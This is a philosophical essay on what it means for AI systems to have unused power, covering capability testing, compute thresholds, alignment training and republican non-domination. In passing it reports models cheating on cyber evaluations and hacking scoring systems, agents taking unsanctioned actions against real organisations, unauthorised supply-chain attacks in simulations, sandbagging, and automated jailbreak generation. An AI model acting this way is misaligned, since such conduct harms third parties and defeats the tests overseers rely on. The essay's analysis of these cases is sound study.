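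Their point supports Morriss against anyone who would exclude an option because nobody would choose it. It doesn't show that the 1/4 will help the province, whose threat to leave has little force as long as the federal government can turn to the province's neighbour.

#### Groups that could act and don't

The collective action problem is a harder test. Lukes and Haglund quote Dowding's view that it lies "at the heart of all considerations of the power structure". Groups differ in how easily they can mobilise, so a group may fail to get what its members want even when nobody is trying to stop it.

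Suppose that 500 tenants of one landlord could get their damp flats repaired if 200 of them gave evidence at a hearing. The repairs are worth £300 to each tenant, whether or not she attends, and attending costs £30 in lost wages. A tenant who considers only her own money will attend only if there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that her attendance decides the outcome. With so many others involved, the chance is likely to be much smaller, so she leaves it to them. They reason in the same way, and the flats stay damp. If there were only ten tenants and the hearing needed all ten, each would know that the repairs depended on her, so the smaller group would be more likely to get its repairs despite having fewer people and less evidence.

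Whether the 500 tenants have the power to get their flats repaired depends on what counts as trying. They would succeed if trying means that 200 of them turn up, but fail if it means that each tenant does what seems best to her, given that she wants the repairs. In Morriss's terms, we could say that they have the ability but lack the ableness. However, the surgeon on the train lacks instruments, while the tenants lack only one another's cooperation, and it is odd to describe their own choices as a condition they happen to be in. I think Dowding is right that we can't find a group's power by adding up what its members could do.

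Lukes and Haglund accept that groups face such problems but argue that the explanation should also look beyond the group. Other people's power may create or worsen the problem, often without any deliberate plan. They note that in the United States the law protects workers poorly against dismissal for organising, employers who break it face mild penalties, and companies can often outlast a strike. If the tenants fear that the landlord will evict anyone who testifies, they stand to lose far more than £30 by attending. This doesn't refute Dowding, because the tenants could fail to act even if the landlord had no such power over them. But we need further evidence to tell whether someone else's power contributed to a group's failure to act.

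### Evidence for a power nobody has used

A claim about power is easier to disprove when it rests on observed effects than when it rests on an unused capacity. If the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had found no difference between the AI and the control conversation, that would have been good evidence that the AI had little power over those participants' attitudes. But when a supposedly powerful lobby loses a vote, its admirers can say that something blocked it, and they can name a different obstacle when it loses the next one. Morriss's account doesn't justify these excuses, because a lobby that fails in nearly all ordinary conditions lacks the ability as well as the ableness, but applying this test requires someone to say beforehand which conditions are ordinary.

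An advantage of the dispositional account is that we can identify a power without waiting for someone to use it. We can tell whether a lump of sugar is soluble by dropping another lump from the same packet into water. Similarly, we can learn what a referee could do by reading the rules and watching other referees.

On Morriss's account, there is a fact about what would happen if someone performed an act, even if no one ever has, and a researcher may get that fact wrong. If she has nothing similar to test, she has to infer the result from the parts that would produce it and whatever might stop them. This is much less certain than testing whether sugar dissolves by putting it in water.

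## When an AI system has a capacity it has never used

It is hard to check whether a government or a company has a power it has never used, because nobody can copy the institution and experiment on the copy. An AI model is easier to study because it consists largely of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training and can copy exactly. Researchers can therefore test one copy for a capacity and learn something about another copy that has never used it.

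Copying also bears on what makes it true that a system can do something it has never done. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this rule covers only things that have been put into water, so it doesn't settle whether dry sugar is soluble. Many philosophers found this gap unacceptable. A similar rule for AI wouldn't settle whether a system has a capacity that nobody has tested. For an AI model, that seems to depend on the weights. According to the same encyclopedia, the philosopher Vihvelin calls abilities "narrow" if they depend only on an agent's internal constitution and "wide" if they also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities, so two copies of a model share them even if one runs inside a bank's payment system and the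 other inside a toy.

### What a capability test can show

A capability test creates the conditions in which a disposition should become visible. The tester gives the model a task and some tools, tells it to attempt the task, and watches what happens.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs such tests for cyberattacks. In one, an attacker has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an initial result of 2 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*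 reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

Three successes are enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack under those conditions, despite the seven failures. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still had the ability to make it. On the philosopher Jaster's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. What counts as "sufficiently high" seems to depend on the purpose. A hospital would not employ a surgeon whose operations succeeded 3 times in 10, but an attacker who can start again after each failure needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance would probably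 be lower against a real company, because the first failed attempt might alert somebody.

Failure is weaker evidence than success. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. It may also fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions ambiguous wording, unstable output and errors in reading the model's answer, and concludes that a single failure is an observation and not a diagnosis. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's second simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment. The institute warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network. By May, the newer version had completed the simulation in 3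 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the earlier version could have done so, but anyone who concluded in April that models of this kind couldn't would have been wrong within weeks.

A model can also fail a test because the tester stops it too early. In its suite of shorter tasks, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It uses this limit to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. In the network simulations, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to improve further with more.

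Passing a test also doesn't prove that a model has the skill being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because someone nearby hates the sound it makes and would tear it apart. Similarly, a model can produce the right result without the skill in question if it finds the solution in a file left on the test computer. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so testers have to look at how a model succeeded. Some cheating does show a different skill, such as when a model breaks into the scoring system.

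In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur also reports that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models could do once inside the network, but not whether they could have got in.

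The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the conditions it tested, since a longer or better-designed test might have revealed more. It is less clear for other conditions, because the simulation had no human defenders and the setup error helped the models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

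#### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

Months before the December test, OpenAI had to decide how to classify Astra. Critical is the highest tier in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to SecurityWeek, a model reaches this tier in cybersecurity if it can, on its own, build attacks that exploit unknown flaws in hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack when given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that after internal evaluations and expert assessments it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI said the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI 2026, safety overview).

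The August statement was that evidence of Astra's incapacity was lacking, which could also be true of a feeble model that nobody had tested properly. The September statement was that Astra had a capacity, which could be true even if Astra never attacked anyone. A company that waited for an attack before accepting that its model was capable of one would commit the exercise fallacy. But a company that restricts every model until it can rule out this capacity could go on testing indefinitely, because failed tests are weak evidence of incapacity. At some point it has to decide how many failed tests, by how well-equipped a tester, are enough.

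Evidence from outside OpenAI partly supports the September classification. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra did get through the institute's December network, which was also hardened. The two findings are consistent because the targets were different and "hardened" covers many levels of security.

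### Skill without access

OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra can find unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". In Morriss's terms, this is an ability. Whether a particular copy of Astra also has the ableness to attack anyone depends on where it is running. A copy that answers customers' questions about parcels and cannot connect to other computers has the ability but not the ableness. Another copy with identical weights may well have both if a company's IT department gives it the company's administrator passwords.

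The same distinction limits what the institute's tests show about models in public use. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and says its results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. As Mathur reports, it also noted that an attacker using such a model would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders.

Ability and ableness matter to different people. A regulator deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights needs to know about ability, because anyone who downloads the weights can supply the tools. A security officer deciding what to monitor tonight needs to know about ableness, which can change in less than a minute because an administrator can grant a permission without retraining the model.

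For most skills, lack of access is a firm limit. A surgeon on a train can't get a scalpel by being good at surgery. Breaking into computers is different because the skill consists partly in gaining access one doesn't have, so a system that is good at it may be able to extend its own ableness. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The agents' conditions evidently differed from those the testers had intended. Withholding a permission removes a system's ableness only if the system can't bypass whatever enforces the restriction.

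### Training compute and the vehicle fallacy

Regulators often need to identify powerful models before anyone has tested them thoroughly, so they use the resources that went into a model as a proxy for its capacity. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

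Treating computation as if it were capability is an instance of the vehicle fallacy, and it can mislead. The research organisation Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scores higher on tests. Ranking the two models by training computation would therefore put the less capable one first. According to Epoch, OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller model, and got better results.

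Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. The AI Security Institute found that models got further in its simulated attacks as it let them use more tokens. The same model can therefore do more for a user who can afford a long run than for one who can't.

There is still a good case for using compute as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is a single number, fairly hard to hide, that a regulator can check against records of chips and electricity, whereas test results depend on how hard the tester tried. Models trained with far more compute have generally been more capable, so a threshold can separate the largest models from the thousands of small ones even if it can't rank the models near the top. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are both above the threshold, the Act treats them alike, so ranking them wrongly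 does no harm.

This defence supports using compute as a reason to examine a model more closely, but not treating a model below the threshold as weak. As developers learn to get more from the same computation, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless somebody revises it or tests the models themselves.

### Unable or unwilling

Developers also try to limit models by training them not to do certain things. Suppose a model can write attack software, and its developer trains it until it never does so, whatever users ask. The model may now lack the power to write such software, or it may still have the power but lack the will. "Will" can mean whatever in the model determines which of its abilities it tries to use, and need not imply that the model has experiences.

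In ordinary life, we usually distinguish power from will easily. A bank clerk may be so honest that she would never steal, but she has the keys to the safe and knows how to open it. Her honesty makes theft very unlikely, but she is still able to steal. Braham and Holler reasoned in the same way about the province that could leave a coalition although it never rationally would. The trained model seems to be in the same position as the clerk, provided it would succeed if it tried.

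*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model from those that are absent. Researchers can bring out a latent capability by prompting the model or by steering it, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs. A model gains an absent capability only through further training. If a reworded request produces the attack software, the capability was latent, just as the glass was fragile inside its packing.

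The paper also defines when a capability is present. Let m be a model's score for a question q and a prompt p. The capability is present if the average score over a range of similar questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline τ:

E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ.

A model that refuses every ordinary request for attack software will score close to zero, so by this formula it lacks the capability over that range of prompts. It may still have the capability over another range, such as prompts designed to get around the refusals. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating such prompts against the best-defended systems. A developer who reports that a model "can't" do something may only have tried the wrong prompts.

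The opposing case starts from people who can't even try, like the man too afraid of heights to attempt the ladder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so Lehrer calls him "utterly unable" to touch one. A mental obstacle can evidently remove an ability as well as a locked door can. If training has left the model with no way to ever start writing attack software, it resembles this man more than the honest clerk.

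The distinction between skill and will may also suit people better than models. A clerk can become dishonest without learning anything new about safes. In a model, the same weights determine both what it can do and what it tries to do, and training may change both at once. The model did not choose its training, but that is a weak reason to conclude that nothing is up to it or that it lacks the capacity. The clerk did not choose her upbringing either, and nobody infers that she can't open the safe.

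#### How to tell them apart

A better test is whether reasons change the behaviour. The honest clerk might open the safe at night if a child were trapped inside, whereas Lehrer's man would leave the red sweet alone even for a large reward. Testers can vary a model's reasons too, for example by telling it that a network's owner has authorised an attack as a security exercise. If the model then carries out the attack, it was only unwilling before. If steering produces the attack but no request or reason does, the model has the skill but can't attempt to use it, as in Lehrer's example. If only further training produces the attack, the model lacks the skill.

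Developers can try to keep a model from learning a skill by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of this method in biological AI models with public weights. It found that the method was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A model that has never learned a skill is like a person who has never learned French, who can't speak it now but could be taught.

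But a model might deliberately perform badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and a tester could then mistake unwillingness for inability. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Until such methods are reliable, a model could refuse or fail many times and still have considerable hidden skill.

#### What alignment training changes

Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. If it makes a model unwilling but still able to do something, it does not reduce the model's power. Dahl's M gives the same result, because it doesn't depend on how likely the model is to act. The training does mean the power has fewer effects, which may be most of what people want from it. But a small chance of failure can matter a great deal in a system that millions of people use. A model that breaks a rule once in a million requests will break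 it about 50 times a day if it receives 50 million requests a day.

If training makes a model unable even to attempt something, it reduces the model's own power. Some of that power may then belong to whoever can undo the training, which could be every user if a cleverly worded prompt is enough, or very few people if it takes the weights and a skilled engineer. A claim that training has made a system "unable" to do harm is therefore incomplete without an account of which attempts to undo the training would fail.

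Training probably affects different models and tasks differently. For one kind of behaviour, there is evidence that it has not even made models reliably unwilling. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through third-party software, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The grid case with a trained system

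Suppose the system in the grid case has never cut off a district because the utility company trained it not to. The company could connect a copy to a simulated network and tell it that a fire at a substation will kill people unless it cuts the current to the surrounding district. If the copy cuts the current, the training has left the system able to do so but unwilling in ordinary circumstances, and the system has the power to cut off a district. It has the ableness as well as the ability, because the real switches respond to its commands and nobody could block the commands in time. The years of steady supply are evidence about how it is likely to use that power.

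Suppose instead that no order or emergency ever leads the copy to try to cut the current, though the switches would still respond if it tried. If the copy really can't try, it lacks the power described in the original case. The company would still have that power because it could retrain the system, and an intruder who got hold of the controls might have it too. The residents' electricity would then depend on what those people decided.

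The company could also fit a lock so that no district loses its supply unless an engineer turns a key. This would remove the system's ableness, whatever the training had done to its will, provided that the system couldn't get round the lock. The lock would also be easier to check than the training, because engineers can send the command to one switch and see whether it opens. Even after a hundred refusals in a simulation, they couldn't be sure what the system would do in the next emergency.

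## Whether unused power over people already harms their standing

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defends a view on which the system in the grid case may already have harmed the residents through its power over them, even if it never cuts anyone off. On this view, a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere in her choices at will, even if nobody ever does. Pettit calls freedom from such power "freedom as non-domination", and the idea belongs to a tradition known as republicanism, after the Roman republic.

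In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit illustrates the idea with the Roman image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Republicans consider him unfree because law and custom let the master treat him however the master pleases, however rarely the master uses that power. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, the slave would be largely free. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, he would also become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, which seems to misdescribe what he has gained.

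Pettit counts four kinds of interference in a choice: removing an option, replacing it with another (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates a choice if he has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time.

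On this account, domination is most clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as moving house or associating with others. People need equal protection in these choices, and enough of it to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Pettit calls this standard the eyeball test. It concerns the reasons people have rather than how they feel, so someone who discovers years later that an official could have evicted her at any time was less free in those years than she thought.

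### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this view to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Many who fear such a system hope to make it "friendly", so that it cares about people's interests. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

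Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument step by step before criticising it. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have this capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

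An "arbitrary" power here is one that the people subject to it do not control, rather than one used at random. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled".

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that they should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. The plan succeeds if the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, but a superintelligence that can do so stops it. Luck thinks the future in which the plan is stopped is better, even though the superintelligence dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as they can be while leaving someone able to stop them when that is right. He compares this power to the power that parents have over children.

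A republican could agree that the second future is better, because destroying other civilisations is not a basic liberty and a law against it need not dominate anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking whether the relationship between parents and children would be worse if it involved less arbitrary power and were otherwise the same. Children's rights reduced the power of parents without destroying family life. By that test, a superintelligence that could prevent atrocities but otherwise had to answer to people would be better still. Luck could reply that his corrupted humanity would use any control over the superintelligence to get its way. That seems right about his example, but the argument then works only if the system has better judgement than the people it restrains. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right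 kind of agent.

He also observes that the same argument would show that people should not want God to exist, because God could interfere in their lives in ways they could not control. This will trouble a republican who hopes there is a God, but other readers may accept it.

### Whether fixed good values would help

Sparrow thinks that even a superintelligence so friendly that it would never want to harm anyone would leave people unfree, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a system with them would be an agent. He also warns that a machine with a fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong about those interests.

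The doubt about agency seems weak because, as Luck replies, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. It is harder to say whether a system that cannot want to interfere is able to interfere at will, which is a version of the earlier question of whether training leaves a model unwilling or unable. Pettit writes that a dominator could interfere "did their will turn in that direction", and this may be true even of a machine whose will cannot turn that way.

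Republicans can partly avoid this puzzle by asking who controls the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of when power stops being arbitrary. The procedural account requires that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control the power and that everyone concerned knows them. The democratic account requires that the people concerned control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When she asks for it back that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her, but he does not dominate her because he is following her instructions.

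A system with good values that nobody could change might satisfy the procedural account, if people knew what the values were and could rely on them. It would not satisfy the democratic account, because people could not give the system a new purpose even if they all agreed on one, whereas Andrea can have her key back tomorrow. They would be more like citizens under a constitution that nobody can amend than like pets, and would depend on the judgement of whoever wrote it. If the system's makers could still change its values, people would depend on the makers instead.

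### Courts and off-switches

Sparrow holds that a government must do more than listen to its citizens. If it fails to convince them that its use of power is justified, they must be able to check that power, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. He assumes, as the literature on superintelligence generally does, that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. It would therefore fail this test even if it consulted everyone before each decision. His conclusion applies only to systems that people can't restrain. It wouldn't apply to an AI system that allocated public housing if a judge could overrule the system and officials obeyed the courts.

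Pettit's theory holds that institutions make power non-arbitrary only if decision-makers give reasons that people can debate in public, everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies hear the objections. An off-switch alone provides none of this. If only the manufacturer can use it, everyone else depends on the manufacturer's will. A switch is also a crude remedy. If the system wrongly refuses a family a flat, the family needs somebody to reverse that decision, not to shut down the whole service. Once a city can't manage without the system, threatening to turn it off may achieve little, even if the switch works.

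Bales, who separates potential from active domination, mentions another possible safeguard. Some AI systems might care about human flourishing and set up institutions that limit what the others can do to people. This could make people much safer, but on the democratic account they would still depend on the systems that protected them.

### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, but he defines agents broadly. A system is an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. His definition covers a local council that makes new plans as problems arise, and even a team of lifeguards with ready-made plans for a few emergencies. If the lifeguards had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the people on the beach. Much AI software seems to meet this definition, whether or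 not it is conscious.

Pettit also requires a dominator to know that it has the means to interfere. A woman who doesn't realise that her spare key fits her neighbour's door cannot enter his house at will. An AI system would presumably need some representation of what it could do to people, and it may be hard to tell whether a given system has one. The people an AI system dominates need not know anything about it.

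The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about being another person's inferior, which he calls subordination. As Pettit describes this view, subordination exists only between individual human beings, and only if the difference in power registers with them, for instance when the stronger exercises the power or the weaker submits to it. Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, and the same presumably applies to ranking a person below a machine. So if standing means social rank, an AI system's unused and unnoticed power doesn't lower anybody's standing. Pettit answers that people in servitude complain first of being at a master's mercy, and that their low rank follows from this.

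Some recent work applies the republican view to existing technology. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican liberty, because they can subconsciously influence people's thoughts and behaviour, and people have little power over the algorithms. Maas's doctoral dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), treats non-domination as an aim in designing digital technology. These concerns do not depend on a superintelligence or the software being an agent. On Lazar's test, if a company keeps effective control of its algorithms, the power belongs to the company.

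### Whether only probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's main critics, think that freedom depends on actual prevention and on how likely it is. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that, on their view, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. Her overall freedom depends on the range of actions she can perform in combination, and it falls as other people become more likely to prevent some of those combinations. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on this view, whether a slave suffers interference is a matter of probability and contingent fact.

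Pettit objects that, on Carter and Kramer's view, a slave could free himself by flattering his master. Kramer answers with the example of Barry, a bully who stops Ernest from eating an apple until Ernest flatters him. The flattery doesn't give Ernest a new freedom, because he was already free to flatter Barry and then eat the apple. But he isn't free to eat it without flattering Barry, and losing that option reduces his overall freedom. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain what is wrong with having a master who must be kept happy.

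Critics of the republican view find much less wrong with a master who would leave the slave alone however the slave behaved. Republicans reply that freedom requires reducing the master's power, and that making him kinder is not enough. They also describe a colony that wins independence from an empire that had mostly neglected it. The new government passes more laws than the empire did, so people suffer more interference, but it seems odd to say that they have become less free. A critic could answer that self-government is valuable for reasons other than freedom. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two sides are describing one phenomenon or two that tend to occur together.

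In practice, the two sides may often recommend the same thing. Moen argues that citizens who can rely on the law to enforce their rights should pass the eyeball test, and that such rights also promote freedom as Carter and Kramer define it. The disagreement may matter little with human rulers, because people with unchecked power so often use it. It could matter a great deal with a well-trained AI system, which might have complete control over something people need and still be less likely to abuse that control than any official.

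### Whether large groups dominate everyone

Kolodny, following Thomas Simpson, objects that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, nobody can escape it. Any person's neighbours could band together and overpower her. The law would not protect her, since the police could join the neighbours.

Pettit replies that an existing agent's ability to interfere is different from the possibility that such an agent will form. Both are reasons to worry, in proportion to how likely interference is, but a person is already under someone's power only if the agent exists. The neighbours have not formed a group that could decide to attack her, so they don't yet dominate her. By contrast, racist customers in a café do dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave. Kolodny responds that people who have the means to combine will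 probably discover that they do. Pettit grants this, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to arise.

His distinction may be harder to apply to AI systems. If copies of one model run a thousand power stations, and each can predict that the others would join it in shutting the stations down, the copies resemble the customers in the café even if they have never exchanged a message.

Other critics object that no institution can make interference impossible. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner answer that institutions only have to stop people from interfering with impunity. As Moen points out, this protection still depends on officials and on social norms that can change. It also works poorly against AI, because fines and prison do not obviously deter software, so people would need some way to block or reverse what the system does.

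### The grid case with and without a veto

The system in the original case can cut off any district, and the residents have no control over whether it does. Because they need electricity to heat their homes and communicate, its power plausibly extends to their basic liberties. If the system represents what a cut-off would do to people, it seems to dominate them on Pettit's view. If it represents only voltage and load, it may not meet his knowledge condition. But the company that owns it could presumably give it new instructions and knows this, so the company would dominate them instead. In either case, the residents' lack of control over the supply makes them less free, even though it doesn't change how they live.

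Now suppose that in one city the system's orders take effect after an hour, during which the district's residents can vote to cancel them. The system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering a cut-off each year, and the residents cancel all but 1 in 1,000 of its orders, so the yearly chance of a cut-off is one in a million. In another city nobody can cancel an order, but the system is so restrained that its yearly chance of ordering a cut-off is also one in a million.

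If only the probability of interference matters, blackouts reduce people's freedom equally in the two cities. Carter and Kramer might still find a small difference, because the veto gives residents one more option. Pettit would see a much larger difference, since the residents without a veto depend entirely on the system's restraint.

The system also has more power in the city without a veto by the standards of Dahl, Weber and Morriss. Suppose that everyone in a district leaves home for the night if the electricity goes off, and nobody does otherwise. Dahl's M, the difference that the system's order makes to the probability of their leaving, is 1 without the veto and 0.001 with it. Weber's measure, the system's chance of prevailing against resistance, is close to certainty without the veto and very small with it. In Morriss's terms, the system has the ableness to cut off a district whatever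 its residents decide only in the city without a veto. All three standards concern what would happen if the system gave the order, whereas the yearly chance of a blackout also depends on how often it is likely to give one. The cities do not differ under Kolodny's idea of subordination, because the system is not a human being.

Who has the veto also matters. If the whole city voted on each order, the other districts could let the system cut off an unpopular district, so its residents would be at the mercy of their neighbours.

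## Power-to and power-over, and whether AI's gain is people's loss

Suppose every home in the grid case had its own generator. The AI system could still open and close the same switches, but it would have much less power over the residents, because they could run their generators if it cut them off. Its power to work the switches and its power over people seem to be different, since the second can shrink while the first stays the same. The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that "power to" and "power over" express different ideas. If she was right, the growing abilities of AI systems aren't enough to show that they are gaining power over people, or that people are losing power.

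Pitkin argued in *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972) that "power to" and "power over" express different ideas (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2*, 2013). They would have to express the same idea if "power" were just a label for certain phenomena, as "copper" is for a metal, but they can differ if we build up the concept from the phrases in which we use it. One man's power over another is relational, but his power to accomplish something by himself is "not relational at all", although it may involve other people if what he can do is social. For example, a castaway alone on an island can have the power to light a fire but can't have power over anyone.

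Vinten (2025), in *Power – A Surveyable Representation*, also draws on Wittgenstein but is more cautious. He argues that a word can express one concept across different "language games", Wittgenstein's name for the activities in which people use words. In his example, an acid's power to dissolve metal and a king's power to dissolve parliament involve the same concept, though it works differently in each case. Pitkin's remarks on the word's origin also seem to support a single concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she related "power" to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able", and took this to suggest that power is a capacity. A landlord's power over a tenant could then be a capacity too, one that happens to concern the tenant. Pitkin shows that nobody can have power-over without other people, but power-over could still be a kind of power-to.

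### One concept or two

Lukes and the philosopher Amy Allen take this further step, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They define power-over as the capacity to impose one's will on others, which makes it a power to bring about what other people do or suffer. Their view can explain the generator example. The system can still open a switch, but it can no longer leave a home dark, so it has lost some power-to as well. It seemed to lose only power-over because the example described power-to in terms of switches and power-over in terms of homes.

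Dowding calls power-to "outcome power" and power-over "social power", which in his usage works by changing other people's incentives. A farmer who can bring in her harvest has outcome power, and a landowner who can make her sell it cheaply by threatening to end her lease has social power. The political theorist Pansardi notes that the distinction has only a residual role in the theory of Dowding's book *Power, Luck and Freedom*.

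Pansardi argued in 2012 that power-to and power-over are two aspects of a single concept, social power, because power-to also involves social relations. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes her claim that the two "refer to the same social facts", which are that somebody's incentives change and somebody obtains an outcome. If an employer offers a clerk a bonus to work on Sunday and the clerk comes in, we can say that the employer had the power to get the work done, or that she had power over the clerk. Even powers that look solitary may depend on other people. The political theorist Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, remarks that a person living in society can lift boulders partly because others are not disposed to stop him, and their disposition may depend on who owns what.

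In a reply the same year, Morriss argued that Pansardi's point about people's dependence on one another is substantive, not conceptual. He cites Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975), in which Friday returns to his island and reports that people in England can live indoors only if they can pay someone. When the tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts, Friday explains that they don't own the land. An English labourer's power to build a hut thus depends on a landlord in a way that an islander's doesn't. On Morriss's view, this is a fact about England, and "able to build a hut" means the same in both places.

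Morriss also wanted a narrower definition of power-over. A highway robber changes his victim's incentives, but a customer who pays the asking price for a car hardly changes the seller's. A good haggler may change them a little, though a professional seller usually has a price below which he won't go. Morriss also raises a problem with adding up powers. Someone may have enough money to buy B's car or C's, but not both. This is easy to describe as a power to buy, but Morriss asks, "What then is your power over B?"

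*Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) calls this exchange inconclusive and proposes an intermediate position. The two sides may differ little when it comes to judging AI. Pansardi still treats power-to and power-over as distinct aspects of one thing, and Morriss can grant that people need one another's cooperation for nearly everything. Neither view implies that when one actor becomes able to do more, someone else becomes able to do less.

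#### Abizadeh's formula

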